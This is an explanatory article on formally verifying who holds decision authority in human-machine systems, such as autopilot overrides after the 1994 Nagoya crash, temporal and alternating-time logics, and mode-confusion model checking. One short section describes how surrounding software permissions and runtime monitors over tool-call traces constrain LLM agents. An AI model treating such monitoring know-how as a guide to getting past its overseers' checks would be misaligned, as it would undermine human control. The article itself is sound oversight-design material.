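# Formal Verification of Who Holds Decision Authority in Human-Machine Systems

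## Decision authority and the methods used to verify it

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to establish what a system can and cannot do. An engineer describes the system in a mathematical language, writes the requirement as a formula, and uses a program or a proof to determine whether the system meets it. Chip makers rely on this technique. A smaller line of work applies it to systems that people and machines control together, where the requirement concerns authority: who may set an aircraft's climb or a car's speed, when control passes between person and machine, and who can overrule whom.

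On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered the go-around lever. This set the aircraft's guidance to climb away from the runway, and the crew then switched on the autopilot with that mode still active. The first officer pushed the control column forward to keep descending, while the autopilot turned the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, towards nose-up. After 18 seconds the stabiliser reached its limit. When the captain gave up the landing and added power, the nose rose to 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled. Seven of the 271 people on board survived.

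The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) pointed out that a force of about 33 pounds on the control column disengaged the autopilot above 1,500 feet. Below that height, in landing or go-around mode, no amount of force on the column disengaged it, and pushing against the autopilot caused the stabiliser to move the opposite way. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed the crew's poor understanding of the override function as one of twelve contributing factors.

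*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a US regulation in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), makes that pilot the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. Nobody can prove or refute this rule as written, because it doesn't specify which functions it covers (for example, the stabiliser as well as the elevators), what input counts as a decision, how quickly the machine has to yield, or whether any mode is exempt. After Nagoya, the NTSB recommended something much closer to a provable requirement, that the autopilot should disconnect when the pilot applies a specified input, "regardless of the altitude or operating mode of the autopilot".

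Under the current US design rule, the eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, each control wheel needs a quick-disconnect control, and the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew forces the controls. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on that rule, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), recommends that a significant force disengage the autopilot, and gives 25 pounds as a suitable figure for some aircraft outside the approach. It also allows designs that never disengage under force, provided the result is harmless. Proving that the pilot's push does no harm would therefore not establish that it gives the pilot control.

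### Authority, ability and responsibility

Decision authority is the recognised power to make a given decision and have the system carry it out. Its holder is the person or machine with that power over a given function at a given moment. An authority transfer is a change of holder, together with the request, acceptance or override that causes it. An override is a transfer that one party can make without the other's consent. The FAA uses "override" more broadly, for any crew action that opposes an engaged autopilot, whether or not it transfers control.

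Authority is distinct from capability and responsibility. Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility*, a thesis on air traffic control, defines capability as the ability to perform an action, authority as the assignment to perform it, and responsibility as a legal or policy designation that makes someone accountable for the outcome. At Nagoya, the first officer could move the elevators throughout, the autopilot controlled the stabiliser, and the captain, as pilot in command, was responsible for both.

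A single scale from "manual" to "automatic" does not capture these distinctions. Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019), in *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*, examined a well-known ten-level scale of automation and found that authority does not pass steadily from person to computer as the levels rise. At the level where a computer acts unless a person vetoes it in time, they place authority mostly with the computer, and responsibility with whichever party made the final decision. Assigning responsibility to a computer is hard to justify if responsibility means answering to a court or a regulator. Elsewhere in the paper, they name the designer as possibly responsible, which is easier to accept.

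Bhattacharyya uses the term authority-responsibility mismatch for cases where a machine makes a decision and a person answers for it. Designers sometimes create a mismatch on purpose, because having a second party check the first provides useful redundancy. But the responsible person must then monitor the machine continuously, since they cannot know in advance when it will fail. They also need much the same information as the machine, and the decision to step in may be hard and leave little time.

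In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, NASA's Neogi, Graydon and colleagues write that such mismatches are becoming more common as machines take over pilots' functions. One example is an automated hover mode that might switch itself on below a certain speed and leave the pilot to keep checking the displays. They disagree with the common conclusion that people are bad at monitoring, because the research usually cited for it found people poor at *passive* monitoring, and how well people monitor depends heavily on the tools and tasks a designer gives them. They also object that US certification requirements still assume that an aircraft is its pilot's tool.

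### States, traces and words about time

To reason about who holds authority and how it transfers, a logician needs a description of how the system changes. This is usually a state machine, which consists of the system's possible states and the steps between them. A state assigns one value to each variable in the description. For example, a crude model of the Nagoya rule has sixteen states, given by four yes-or-no variables: whether the autopilot is on, whether the aircraft is below 1,500 feet, whether landing or go-around mode is active, and whether a pilot is pushing hard on the column. A trace is the sequence of states and events in one run of the system.

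Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in a trace. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) credit Amir Pnueli with suggesting its use for programs that run without end, such as operating systems. Four of its common operators refer to the future, while "since" refers to the past. The *Temporal Logic* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes "since" and "until" to work by Kamp in 1968.

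| Operator | Symbol | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G | true now and in every later state | The disconnect button always works. |
| eventually | F | true now or in some later state | The warning eventually sounds. |
| next | X | true in the state right after this one | The pilot has control in the next state. |
| until | U | one thing stays true up to a state where another is true, and that state does come | The autopilot flies until the pilot takes over. |
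| since | S | one thing was true at some earlier state, and another has been true from then on | The pilot has flown since the autopilot disconnected. |

"Next" means the next step of the model, which isn't necessarily the next tick of a clock. In the online course lesson *Liveness*, Lamport warns against reading every step as time moving forward.

A standard use of "always" is to specify mutual exclusion, which means that two processes are never in their critical sections (the parts of a program that only one may run at a time) together. Pilots learn a similar rule. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reported that crews are taught that only one pilot, human or automatic, should be flying at any moment, but that in each of the cases researchers and the NTSB studied, pilots tried to overpower the autopilot by hand. The aircraft still allowed traces that broke the rule, even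 though training had made it familiar.

A system can take more than one step from most states, so it has many possible paths. Clarke and colleagues describe a branching logic in which each operator carries a prefix, either "on every path" or "on some path". A handover is inevitable if the pilot eventually has control on every path, and possible if this happens on at least one. The Nagoya crew had a path to control, since they could have chosen another autopilot mode on the control panel.

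The assurance that "the pilot can always take over" combines the two prefixes. It means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads to the pilot having control. Clarke and colleagues give a similar requirement, that a system can always be restarted, as an example of what linear temporal logic cannot express, since it judges one trace at a time. The assurance is also a rather weak guarantee of the pilot's authority, because the path may depend on a step that only the autopilot can take.

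### What each method can establish

Model checking exhaustively searches the reachable states of a finite model for a violation of a formula. Suppose the formula requires that whenever a pilot pushes hard, the autopilot is off in the next state. On the sixteen-state model, the search would find a state in which the aircraft is low and in go-around mode, the pilot is pushing hard, and the autopilot is on, followed by a state in which the autopilot is still on. That sequence is a counterexample, and Clarke and colleagues note that some people use model checking only to find counterexamples. If the search finds no violation, the formula holds for all runs of the model, including those that never end.

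Theorem proving does not need a finite list of states. An expert starts from axioms and builds a proof with a program called a proof assistant. The resulting theorem holds wherever its stated assumptions hold, and it can cover every possible altitude instead of two bands. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu found in their 2013 review, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, that theorem proving took a great deal of work by highly trained people. They also thought it less likely than model checking to reveal unanticipated behaviour, because the analyst steers the proof.

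Both methods are applied before the system runs, while a runtime monitor checks the system as it runs. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as something that reads a finite trace and returns a verdict. A monitor can work without a model, so it can check a black-box system, but its findings apply only to the current run.

Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor needs at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. One of their examples is the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its initialisation function. The verdict becomes permanently false if the bad thing happens first, and permanently true if the call comes first. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive, and reporting true or false would be misleading. Monitoring in this sense only detects whether a property holds, while runtime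 enforcement uses the monitor to block, change or replace actions so that the property stays true.

### Safety, liveness and the limits of a model

Some properties keep a monitor at "inconclusive" forever. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this precise by requiring that any run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can undo the violation. A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, and every finite beginning of a run can still continue in a way that satisfies it.

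"The autopilot never switches itself on" is a safety property, while "a pilot who asks for control eventually gets it" is a liveness property. No finite recording can show that this liveness property has been violated, since the pilot might get control after the recording stops. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the autopilot flies until the pilot takes over" combines the safety property that the autopilot does not stop flying before the pilot takes over with the liveness property that the pilot eventually takes over.

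Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Lamport gives the example of a program that must finish within a billion years. This is a safety property because a finite part of the run is enough to show that the program missed the deadline. A pilot close to the ground needs a handover within a set time, such as two seconds, and a monitor can detect when that limit is exceeded. Lamport still considers liveness worth checking, because a program that never terminates will not terminate within a billion years either. Similarly, a counterexample in which the handover never happens is enough to reject a design before anyone measures a delay.

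The number of states limits model checking in practice. Adding thirty yes-or-no variables to the small Nagoya model would take it from sixteen states to about 17 billion. A system of *n* components with *m* states each can have *mⁿ* states, which Clarke and colleagues call the state explosion problem. Checking a formula in their branching logic takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, so even a short formula can take a long time to check on an enormous model. Listing states one by one works for systems of about a million states. Engineers can check far larger systems by representing large sets of states compactly or by leaving out details they judge inessential.

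If that judgement is wrong, the proof applies to a different system from the real one. Bolton and colleagues point out that an invalid model can show problems that the real system does not have and miss ones that it does. In February 1991, for example, an Interflug Airbus A310 approaching Moscow pitched up while its crew were unknowingly working against the autopilot. According to the NTSB, the autopilot disengaged when the aircraft climbed above 1,500 feet. The crew did not know the stabiliser's position, and the aircraft pitched up twice more before they recovered. The sixteen-state model does not include the stabiliser, so that transfer of authority would count as a success in it.

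### LLM agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. An LLM agent is such a model carrying out a task through tool calls, which are structured requests to run an external function, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software around it runs the function or rejects the request, then returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. As of late 2026, agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so one human instruction can lead to a long series of calls that nobody reviews individually.

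The surrounding software also sets the permissions. It might let an agent read every file in a project, hold any payment until a person approves it, and refuse all deletions. An agent can request almost any action by writing text, but it can perform only those the software carries out. If a careless setting allows a deletion that nobody meant to permit, the agent had the ability to delete the file but not the authority, and a person or company is still responsible for the loss. Engineers can monitor a language model without a table of modes like the one in an autopilot's manual, because a monitor for a black box needs only a trace of its behavior. The sequence of tool calls provides that trace, and the surrounding software can record and check it as it grows.

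## Writing authority rules as logical formulas

The six rules below govern authority over a single function, such as an aircraft's pitch. Each is written in words and in temporal logic. H means the human holds authority over the function, and M means the machine does. Lower-case words stand for events. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and F≤T means "within T time units".

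| Rule | Formula | A violating trace ends with |
|---|---|---|
| There is at least one holder at all times. | G (H ∨ M) | a state in which nobody holds authority |
| There is at most one holder. | G ¬(H ∧ M) | a state in which both hold it |
| No transfer happens without acceptance. | G ((¬H ∧ X H) → accept) | the human becoming holder without having accepted |
| An override takes effect at the next step. | G (override → X H) | an override, then a state in which the human is not the holder |
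| Someone answers a request, or a safe stop begins, within a deadline. | G (request → F≤T (answer ∨ stop)) | the deadline passing with neither event |
| The machine acts only if it has a grant that nobody has revoked since. | G (act → (¬revoke S grant)) | an action with no grant in force |

The acceptance rule covers transfers to the human, and a designer would add a matching rule for transfers to the machine. All six rules are safety properties, because a finite trace can violate each of them. This includes the rule that somebody always holds authority, although it sounds like a liveness property. A runtime monitor can detect a violation of any of the rules but can't necessarily prevent it.

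Writing the rules as formulas exposes gaps in the English versions. Suppose a pilot presses the override button but not a separate "accept" button. The override rule requires the human to hold authority in the next state and the acceptance rule forbids it, so no next state satisfies both. The easiest repair is to count an override as an acceptance. The drawback is that accidental presses then count too, and the Nagoya accident began when the first officer triggered a lever by accident.

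A search for contradictions among the rules would miss this conflict, because it only checks whether at least one trace satisfies all of them. Many traces do, such as those in which the pilot always presses both buttons together. Ouaknine and Worrell proved in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* that a program can always determine whether such a trace exists for rules written in a timed logic that includes invariants (conditions that hold in every state) and responses with deadlines. But a designer needs to know whether the system can keep the rules whatever the pilot presses, which is a stronger condition.

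The rule about grants applies to an LLM agent's tool call as easily as to a movement of the elevators. Its "since" formula holds if a grant has occurred up to now and no revocation has occurred after it. If a grant and a revocation occur in the same state, the formula lets the machine act, because the revocation did not come after the grant. Replacing "grant" with "grant ∧ ¬revoke" gives the revocation priority.

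"Until" needs similar care. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule from the European Train Control System under which an emergency brake command "shall not be revoked until" the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the event. The rule only forbids an early release. The obvious translation, brake U release, also requires that the release eventually come, so a driver who never acknowledged the event would violate it. A more accurate formula is (brake U release) ∨ G brake, which holds even if the brakes stay on forever.

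### Turning "eventually" into a deadline

Without its deadline, the rule about requests would be a liveness property, G (request → F (answer ∨ stop)). Sogokon and colleagues call this a response pattern and say it is very common. The University of Kaiserslautern's *Bounded Response*, an entry in a catalogue of specification patterns, adds a maximum delay. Its example is a machine that must inform the user within 11 time units of detecting a malfunction.

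If time advances in steps, F≤3 is shorthand for "the event happens now, or one, two or three steps from now". A request at step 10 with no answer and no stop by step 13 violates the rule, and nothing that happens later can repair it. With a continuous clock, this also depends on the implicit assumption that time keeps advancing, which Henzinger (1992) used in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* to explain why deadlines behave like safety properties. If a model allowed infinitely many steps before the deadline, no finite trace could show that anyone had missed it.

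The rule includes the safe stop because no design of the car alone can guarantee that the driver will answer a takeover request within ten seconds, whereas the car can begin a stop without help. The rule guarantees only that the stop begins by the deadline, so the designer has to choose a deadline that leaves enough time to finish it.

### A handover with two flags

Suppose the human and the machine each keep an "I have control" flag. The human's flag might be a lit button on the pilot's panel. Each party can change only its own flag, and a message sent in one state arrives in the next. The machine starts with control and is to hand it to the human, so the designer has to decide when the machine should lower its flag.

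One option is to lower the flag on sending the handover message.

| Step | Machine's flag | Human's flag | Message on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up | down | none |
| 1 | **down** | **down** | "You have control" |
| 2 | down | up | none |

A model checker would return steps 0 and 1 as a counterexample to "at least one holder". The other option is to wait for an acknowledgement.

| Step | Machine's flag | Human's flag | Message on its way |
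|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up | down | none |
| 1 | up | down | "You have control" |
| 2 | **up** | **up** | "I have control" |
| 3 | down | up | none |

Here, steps 0 to 2 are a counterexample to "at most one holder". Faster messages shorten the period with two holders but don't eliminate it, because the machine can't detect that the human's flag has gone up until a message arrives.

The choice matters more when messages can be lost. If the network loses the handover message, a machine that lowered its flag on sending leaves the function with no holder indefinitely, whereas a machine that waits for an acknowledgement stays in control, which is usually a better failure. If the network loses the acknowledgement instead, the waiting machine never lowers its flag, and each party continues to treat itself as in control.

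Either failure can be dangerous. At Nagoya, the pilot and the autopilot worked against each other. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, warns about the opposite case, in which each party expects the other to act. It recommends recording who controlled the system, when authority changed, and whether the recipient took over.

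A single arbiter removes the conflict by replacing the two flags with one variable, "holder", whose value is either "human" or "machine". A variable has exactly one value in each state, so both rules about the number of holders are true by construction. The designer now has to trust the arbiter to keep running and to change the value only after an accepted handover or an override. The actuators must also accept commands only from the recorded holder. The light on the pilot's panel may still lag behind the arbiter's record by a step, but the lag no longer affects whose commands the aircraft follows.

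A failed arbiter blocks every override that passes through it. A designer could add an override that bypasses the arbiter, but that creates another route to the actuators, so two parties could again hold authority at the same time.

Alternatively, the parties can agree on a switching time. For example, the machine proposes at step 1 that control pass at step 5, the human's acceptance reaches the machine at step 3, and both flags change at step 5. This works only if the two clocks agree. Neither party holds authority for one step if the machine's clock is a step ahead, and both hold it for one step if the machine's clock is a step behind.

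The parties also have to trust the network to deliver the acceptance. If the network loses it, the human raises a flag at step 5 while the machine keeps its own flag up. Another round of confirmation doesn't solve this, since whoever sends the last message can't know whether it arrived. Agreeing on a time also doesn't work for an override, which has to take effect at the next step.

### Possibility and power

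The formulas so far describe which events happen and in what order, but not what anyone has the power to bring about. For example, an autopilot that locks the override button whenever it is on satisfies the rule G (override → X H), because no override ever occurs.

Branching-time logic can at least state that the human can always take over, written AG EF H in Sogokon and colleagues' notation. This guarantee is weak when the machine has to cooperate, as a comparison of two designs shows. In both, the autopilot starts with control, the pilot can request control or wait, and the autopilot can yield or hold. Once the pilot has control, the pilot keeps it.

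| Pilot's move | Autopilot's move | Next holder, consent design | Next holder, override design |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | yield | pilot | pilot |
| request | hold | autopilot | pilot |
| wait | yield or hold | autopilot | autopilot |

In both the consent and override designs, control can stay with the autopilot or pass to the pilot at each step. If the states record only who holds control, the two designs have the same traces and satisfy the same ordinary temporal formulas, including AG EF H. However, the pilot can take control at any time in the override design but may never get it in the consent design.

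Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can distinguish the override design from the consent design. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman replaced "on every path" and "on some path" with an operator that names a group of players. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the players in group A have a strategy that makes ψ true whatever the other players do. While the autopilot has control, ⟨⟨pilot⟩⟩ X H is true in the override design, but even ⟨⟨pilot⟩⟩ F H is false in the consent design, because the autopilot can keep control forever. Alur and colleagues say that ordinary branching-time logic expresses "collaborative possibility" and ATL expresses "adversarial possibility".

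ATL formulas describe a concurrent game structure, which is a state machine that records each player's choices. It has finite sets of players and states, and it specifies which propositions are true and which moves each player has in each state. All players move at once in every step. If they choose moves j₁ to jₖ in state q, a transition function δ gives the next state, δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ). A player's strategy specifies a move for each possible history of states.

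To check ⟨⟨pilot⟩⟩ F H, a program starts with the states in which H is true. It then adds every state from which the pilot has a move that leads into this set whatever the autopilot does, and repeats this step until the set stops growing. In the override design, the program adds the state in which the autopilot has control on the first pass, because the pilot's request succeeds whether the autopilot chooses "yield" or "hold". In the consent design, the program adds nothing, because the autopilot can block the request with "hold".

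Alur and colleagues apply the logic to a train and a railway gate controller. A train outside the gate can request entry, and the controller can grant, deny or delay the request. A train with a grant can enter or give up the grant. They find that the controller can keep out any train without a grant, but cannot force a train to enter. Once a train is inside, the controller can override it by forcing it out in the next step. But between the grant and the entry, only the train has a choice of moves, so the controller can't withdraw its permission.

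The controller may refuse forever, so the train is guaranteed to get in only if we assume the controller is fair. The train has a winning strategy if the controller must keep granting some requests as long as it keeps receiving them. Requiring the controller only to answer every request is not enough, because it could deny them all. A pilot in the consent design would need a similar assumption about the autopilot.

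A strategy can also exist without the person knowing about it. In standard ATL, a pilot's strategy may depend on every detail of past states, including an autopilot mode the pilot has not noticed. The Nagoya crew could have selected another mode, so a model of their aircraft might well satisfy "the crew can regain control". Alur and colleagues showed that when players see only part of the state, checking ATL becomes undecidable in general, so no program can give the right answer in every case.

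With full information, checking takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, as in ordinary model checking, and each state needs a transition for every combination of moves. For example, if five players have four moves each, a single state needs 1,024 transitions.

A richer version, ATL*, allows any temporal formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. It can express whether a system can keep a whole set of rules whatever its users do, the question raised by the conflict between override and acceptance. Checking ATL* takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

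### Protection envelopes

People do not follow strategies exactly, and a guarantee that fails after one small departure is of limited use. Bass, Bolton and colleagues address this in *Toward an Integrated Model Checking, Theorem Proving and Simulation Framework* (2012), part of a project on authority and autonomy that NASA partly funded. They classify a sequence of actions as safe if it never leads to a loss, and as effective if it makes progress. Recommended sequences follow the written task description.

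The protection envelope is a set of sequences that, as Bass and colleagues stress, engineers deliberately design to be safe. Inside it, an operator can depart from the recommended procedure without reaching a hazard. Warnings let the designer make assumptions about what operators will do, but a sequence that a designer warns against is not always hazardous.

Bass and colleagues write the envelope as a formula in linear temporal logic. They then model the behaviour of the people and the automation as a concurrent game structure, chosen because it identifies the different parties and the actions each one takes, and check whether the model satisfies the formula. Because a linear formula covers only the traces in the model, this check can show that the modelled behaviour stays inside the envelope, but not that a pilot has the power to bring the aircraft back. A related project, described in CPS-VO's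 *TC: Small: Formalizing Operator Task Analysis*, specified its envelopes in alternating-time temporal logic, which can express that power.

The NASA-funded project used continuous descent arrivals as its scenario. In these arrivals, an aircraft descends from high altitude to the final approach path without levelling off, which reduces noise on the ground. The level segments in conventional arrivals make it easier for air traffic controllers to space and sequence aircraft. Bass and colleagues describe the project's methods and tools but do not report a verified arrival procedure. They say some of the methods were not yet ready to be used on their own, and combining them into one framework needed more work.

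Mansky and Gunter (2012), in *Using Locales to Define a Rely-Guarantee Temporal Logic*, treat the envelope as an assumption about the other party. In their example, two agents each have a toggle for the same light. The light changes if exactly one of them pushes and otherwise stays as it is. Neither agent alone can guarantee that the light will eventually come on and stay on, because the other can always prevent it. If agent A can rely on agent B to eventually stop pushing, A can guarantee the result by pushing whenever the light is off.

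Mansky and Gunter argue that when components work together, what one of them *can* guarantee matters less than what it *will* guarantee. Their logic has an operator for assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component guarantees if its surroundings behave as assumed. An example is "A keeps the light on, provided B eventually stops pushing". They proved that two contracts can be combined if each party's assumption and guarantee together imply the other party's assumption. When the other party is a pilot, the assumption is about human behaviour, so no proof about the machine can show that it is true.

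### Handing over control of a variable

ATL takes each player's moves as given and has no operation for giving a power away. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2010) starts by defining power as the ability to set a variable. Each yes-or-no variable belongs to exactly one agent. The formula ◇ᵢφ means that agent i can make φ true by changing its own variables while everything else stays the same. An agent controls φ if it can make φ true and can make it false.

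A transfer, written i ⇝ₚ j, passes control of variable p from agent i to agent j. It is possible only if i already controls p, and it leaves the value of p unchanged. Suppose p is true while an aircraft is in climb mode. After the autopilot transfers p to the pilot, the aircraft is still in climb mode, but the pilot can now change it. This is realistic, since a pilot who takes over inherits whatever the machine last set.

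The operator ◇ expresses a weaker power than ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ because it covers only the case where no other agent acts. Adding □, which means "whatever these agents do", lets the logic express the stronger kind. For example, ◇₁□₂φ means that agent 1 can set its variables so that φ holds however agent 2 then sets its own.

Each variable has exactly one controller, so the logic automatically satisfies the rules requiring at least one holder and at most one, in effect assuming a perfect arbiter. It does not require the receiver to accept a transfer, since the giver acts alone. A designer can add this requirement by placing a test before the transfer, so that agent i hands over p only if a variable that agent j controls shows that j has agreed. Overrides are impossible in the basic logic because only the current controller can give a variable away.

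Van der Hoek and colleagues call the power to set a variable first-order control and the power to transfer it second-order control. In the basic logic, the same agent always has both. They note that human societies often separate the two, for example when people let someone make a choice for them but don't want that person to pass the power on. They sketch an extension with two lists, one of who can set each variable and one of who can transfer it. An agent on the transfer list can move a variable from its current holder to anyone, including itself, so it can override the holder. The transfer list itself is fixed, although they suggest that further levels could govern changes to it.

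*Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) makes a similar distinction for drone operators. A drone might land under manual control, automatically with no possible intervention, or automatically with an operator who can disconnect the autopilot. Each mode fixes who has authority during the landing, and a second level of authority determines who selects the mode. An operator may therefore choose an automatic landing over which they then have no authority.

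In an example from van der Hoek and colleagues, a server controls one variable and one of two clients controls another. The server can therefore ensure that the variables are never both true, and the clients can always make at least one true. From time to time, the server gives its variable to the client that has none, and the other client then gives its variable to the server. Van der Hoek and colleagues state that the server and clients keep these powers through any number of exchanges.

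The formula's guarantee covers only the state after each complete exchange. Between the two transfers, the clients control both variables, so the server temporarily cannot prevent both from being true. If the transfers happened in the opposite order, the server would briefly control both variables and the clients would have no power. A real system would need to make the exchange a single step or stop everyone from acting until it finished.

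In another example, several agents sit in a ring, and each can raise a flag to request control of a shared resource. The agent that has the resource passes it to the next agent in the ring whose flag is up. If an agent raises its flag, it controls the resource after the handover program has run. This guarantee depends on every agent running that program, since nothing in the logic forces the current holder to give up the resource.

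Van der Hoek and colleagues proved that checking a formula in the logic with transfers is PSPACE-complete, as it was in the earlier logic with fixed control. The memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, but the known methods can take exponential time. This result is not directly comparable with ATL's linear-time result, which assumes the input is a full table of states and moves, because the input here is a short list of agents and variables. Three agents and ten variables allow 59,049 distributions of control and 1,024 combinations of values, which together give about 60 million situations.

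The logic also has no clock and no "always" or "until" for the agents' ordinary actions, so it cannot express the deadline on requests. To check deadlines and transfers together, a designer can record the holder as an ordinary variable in a concurrent game structure and make handing over one of the moves, though this makes the model larger.

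## Checking aircraft automation against a model of the pilot

A pilot who is able to take control can still fail to do so because they are wrong about what the automation is doing. In mode confusion, the operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is actually in another. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, in which 73% had at some point selected a wrong mode by accident and 61% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them.

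Checking a formula that covers only modes and moves cannot reveal a pilot's false belief, so the pilot has to be part of the model. Some engineers have modelled what the pilot believes about the automation, and others have modelled what the pilot is supposed to do.

### A climb through 5,000 feet

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet. They levelled off near 5,500 feet instead, which on a real flight could have put them in another aircraft's airspace. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) used the incident to show how a program could find such problems.

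Depending on its pitch mode, the autopilot makes the aircraft climb at a set vertical speed, climb at whatever rate keeps a set airspeed, or hold its altitude. The pilot can also arm an altitude limit, which makes the aircraft level off at the altitude set on a dial. Near that altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to a fourth pitch mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. The mode change also disarms the limit. If the pilot then selects one of the climbing modes, the autopilot no longer stops the climb at the set altitude.

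The captain set the dial to 5,000 feet, which armed the limit, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to the airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered the levelling-off mode and disarmed the limit. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode. As the aircraft passed its assigned altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm."

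The limit had in fact armed and then disarmed. The only sign was that one window on the display went from "ALT" to blank. The captain had authority over the climb rate throughout and used it, but setting the rate also cancelled an earlier instruction about where to stop climbing.

### The pilot's belief as a second machine

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: the pitch mode, which has four values, and whether the limit is armed. Six rules change these variables. Four apply to pilot actions, one for selecting each of the three ordinary pitch modes and one for pressing the button that arms or disarms the limit. The other two apply when the aircraft approaches the set altitude ("near") and when it reaches it ("arrived").

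He then added a third variable, the idealised "capture", to represent what a pilot might reasonably believe. In this simpler picture, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and the limit controls whether the climb ends. The button switches the idealised capture on and off, and reaching the altitude also switches it off. The "near" event does not affect it, because the pilot's picture has no levelling-off mode.

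A simpler picture is not necessarily a wrong one. A pilot can ignore the levelling-off mode if it only carries out what the armed limit promised. Rushby therefore did not require the two descriptions to match in every detail. He required an invariant to hold in every reachable state:

capture ↔ (armed ∨ levelling off)

The property checked was that the pilot believes the aircraft will stop at the set altitude if and only if the autopilot is set to stop there. Murφ, a program that tries the rules in every possible order, found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer.

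| Event | Pitch mode | Limit armed | Pilot's idealised capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | vertical speed | no | off |
| pilot presses the button | vertical speed | yes | on |
| aircraft nears the altitude | levelling off | no | on |
| pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | **no** | **on** |

This counterexample follows the same sequence of events as the simulator incident, although the model contains no numerical altitudes, speeds or climb rates. The model also allows physically impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before getting near it. Rushby left these in because the invariant is a safety property: if a model with too many behaviours never violates it, a more realistic model with fewer of those behaviours won't either. The extra behaviours occasionally cause false alarms, which an analyst can remove by adding detail. Rushby did not claim that his rules matched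 the real MD-88, so the result shows that the method can find this type of flaw, but not that the aircraft had it in exactly this form.

Other researchers had written the operator's expectations as temporal formulas. Rushby thought this would be difficult here, partly because an expectation such as "arming the limit eventually leads to levelling off" needs the exception "unless the pilot disarms it". That exception is fairly easy to write, as G (arm → F (level ∨ disarm)). His stronger reason is that the formula connects a mode to the aircraft reaching an altitude, so the model would have to represent climbing and height, which would make it much larger. Comparing two sets of modes avoids the need to represent them.

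### Three counterexamples and three repairs

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the flaw by examining a formal specification by hand. They proposed keeping the limit armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude and enters altitude-hold mode. Rushby made the equivalent changes to his rules and ran the search again.

The model checker returned a second counterexample with only two actions. The pilot arms the limit and then selects altitude hold, perhaps to pause the climb. Under the repaired rules, entering altitude hold disarms the limit, but the pilot still believes it is armed. Leveson and Palmer's specification had the same problem. They had cautioned, however, that their repair might interfere with other goals. Rushby decided that altitude hold should suspend the limit without disarming it, so that it would apply again when the climb resumed.

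In the third counterexample, the pilot arms the limit, then presses the button again to cancel it after the aircraft has started to level off. This disarms the limit, and the pilot expects the climb to continue. But the autopilot is still in the levelling-off mode, so the aircraft stops climbing. Rushby saw no obvious best answer and, for simplicity, made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode.

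The next search found no errors. The limit has two values and the pitch mode has four, which gives eight combinations, but the autopilot can no longer be levelling off while the limit is disarmed, so only seven states are reachable. The program fired rules 41 times in total. Five rules fired in all seven states, and the button rule fired in the six states where the button works.

Rushby's last repair disabled the whole button rule in the levelling-off mode, which changed the model of the pilot as well as the autopilot. Pressing the button in this mode no longer changes the modelled pilot's belief. The repair therefore represents a pilot who understands how the button behaves in a mode that was originally missing from the pilot's mental model. A real pilot who didn't know that the button has no effect in this mode would press it, expect to keep climbing, and be surprised.

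The repair also reduces the pilot's authority. To cancel a level-off in the final model, the pilot must select a climbing mode and then press the button. If another "near" event occurs between the two actions, the autopilot returns to the levelling-off mode and the button stops working again. Leveson and Palmer warned that their design might need an extra condition to prevent such "ping-ponging" between modes. The invariant holds throughout because it only requires the pilot to be right about what the aircraft will do. Checking whether the pilot can make it do something else would require a different kind of formula, such as ⟨⟨pilot⟩⟩ F climb.

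### A display light for a forgetful pilot

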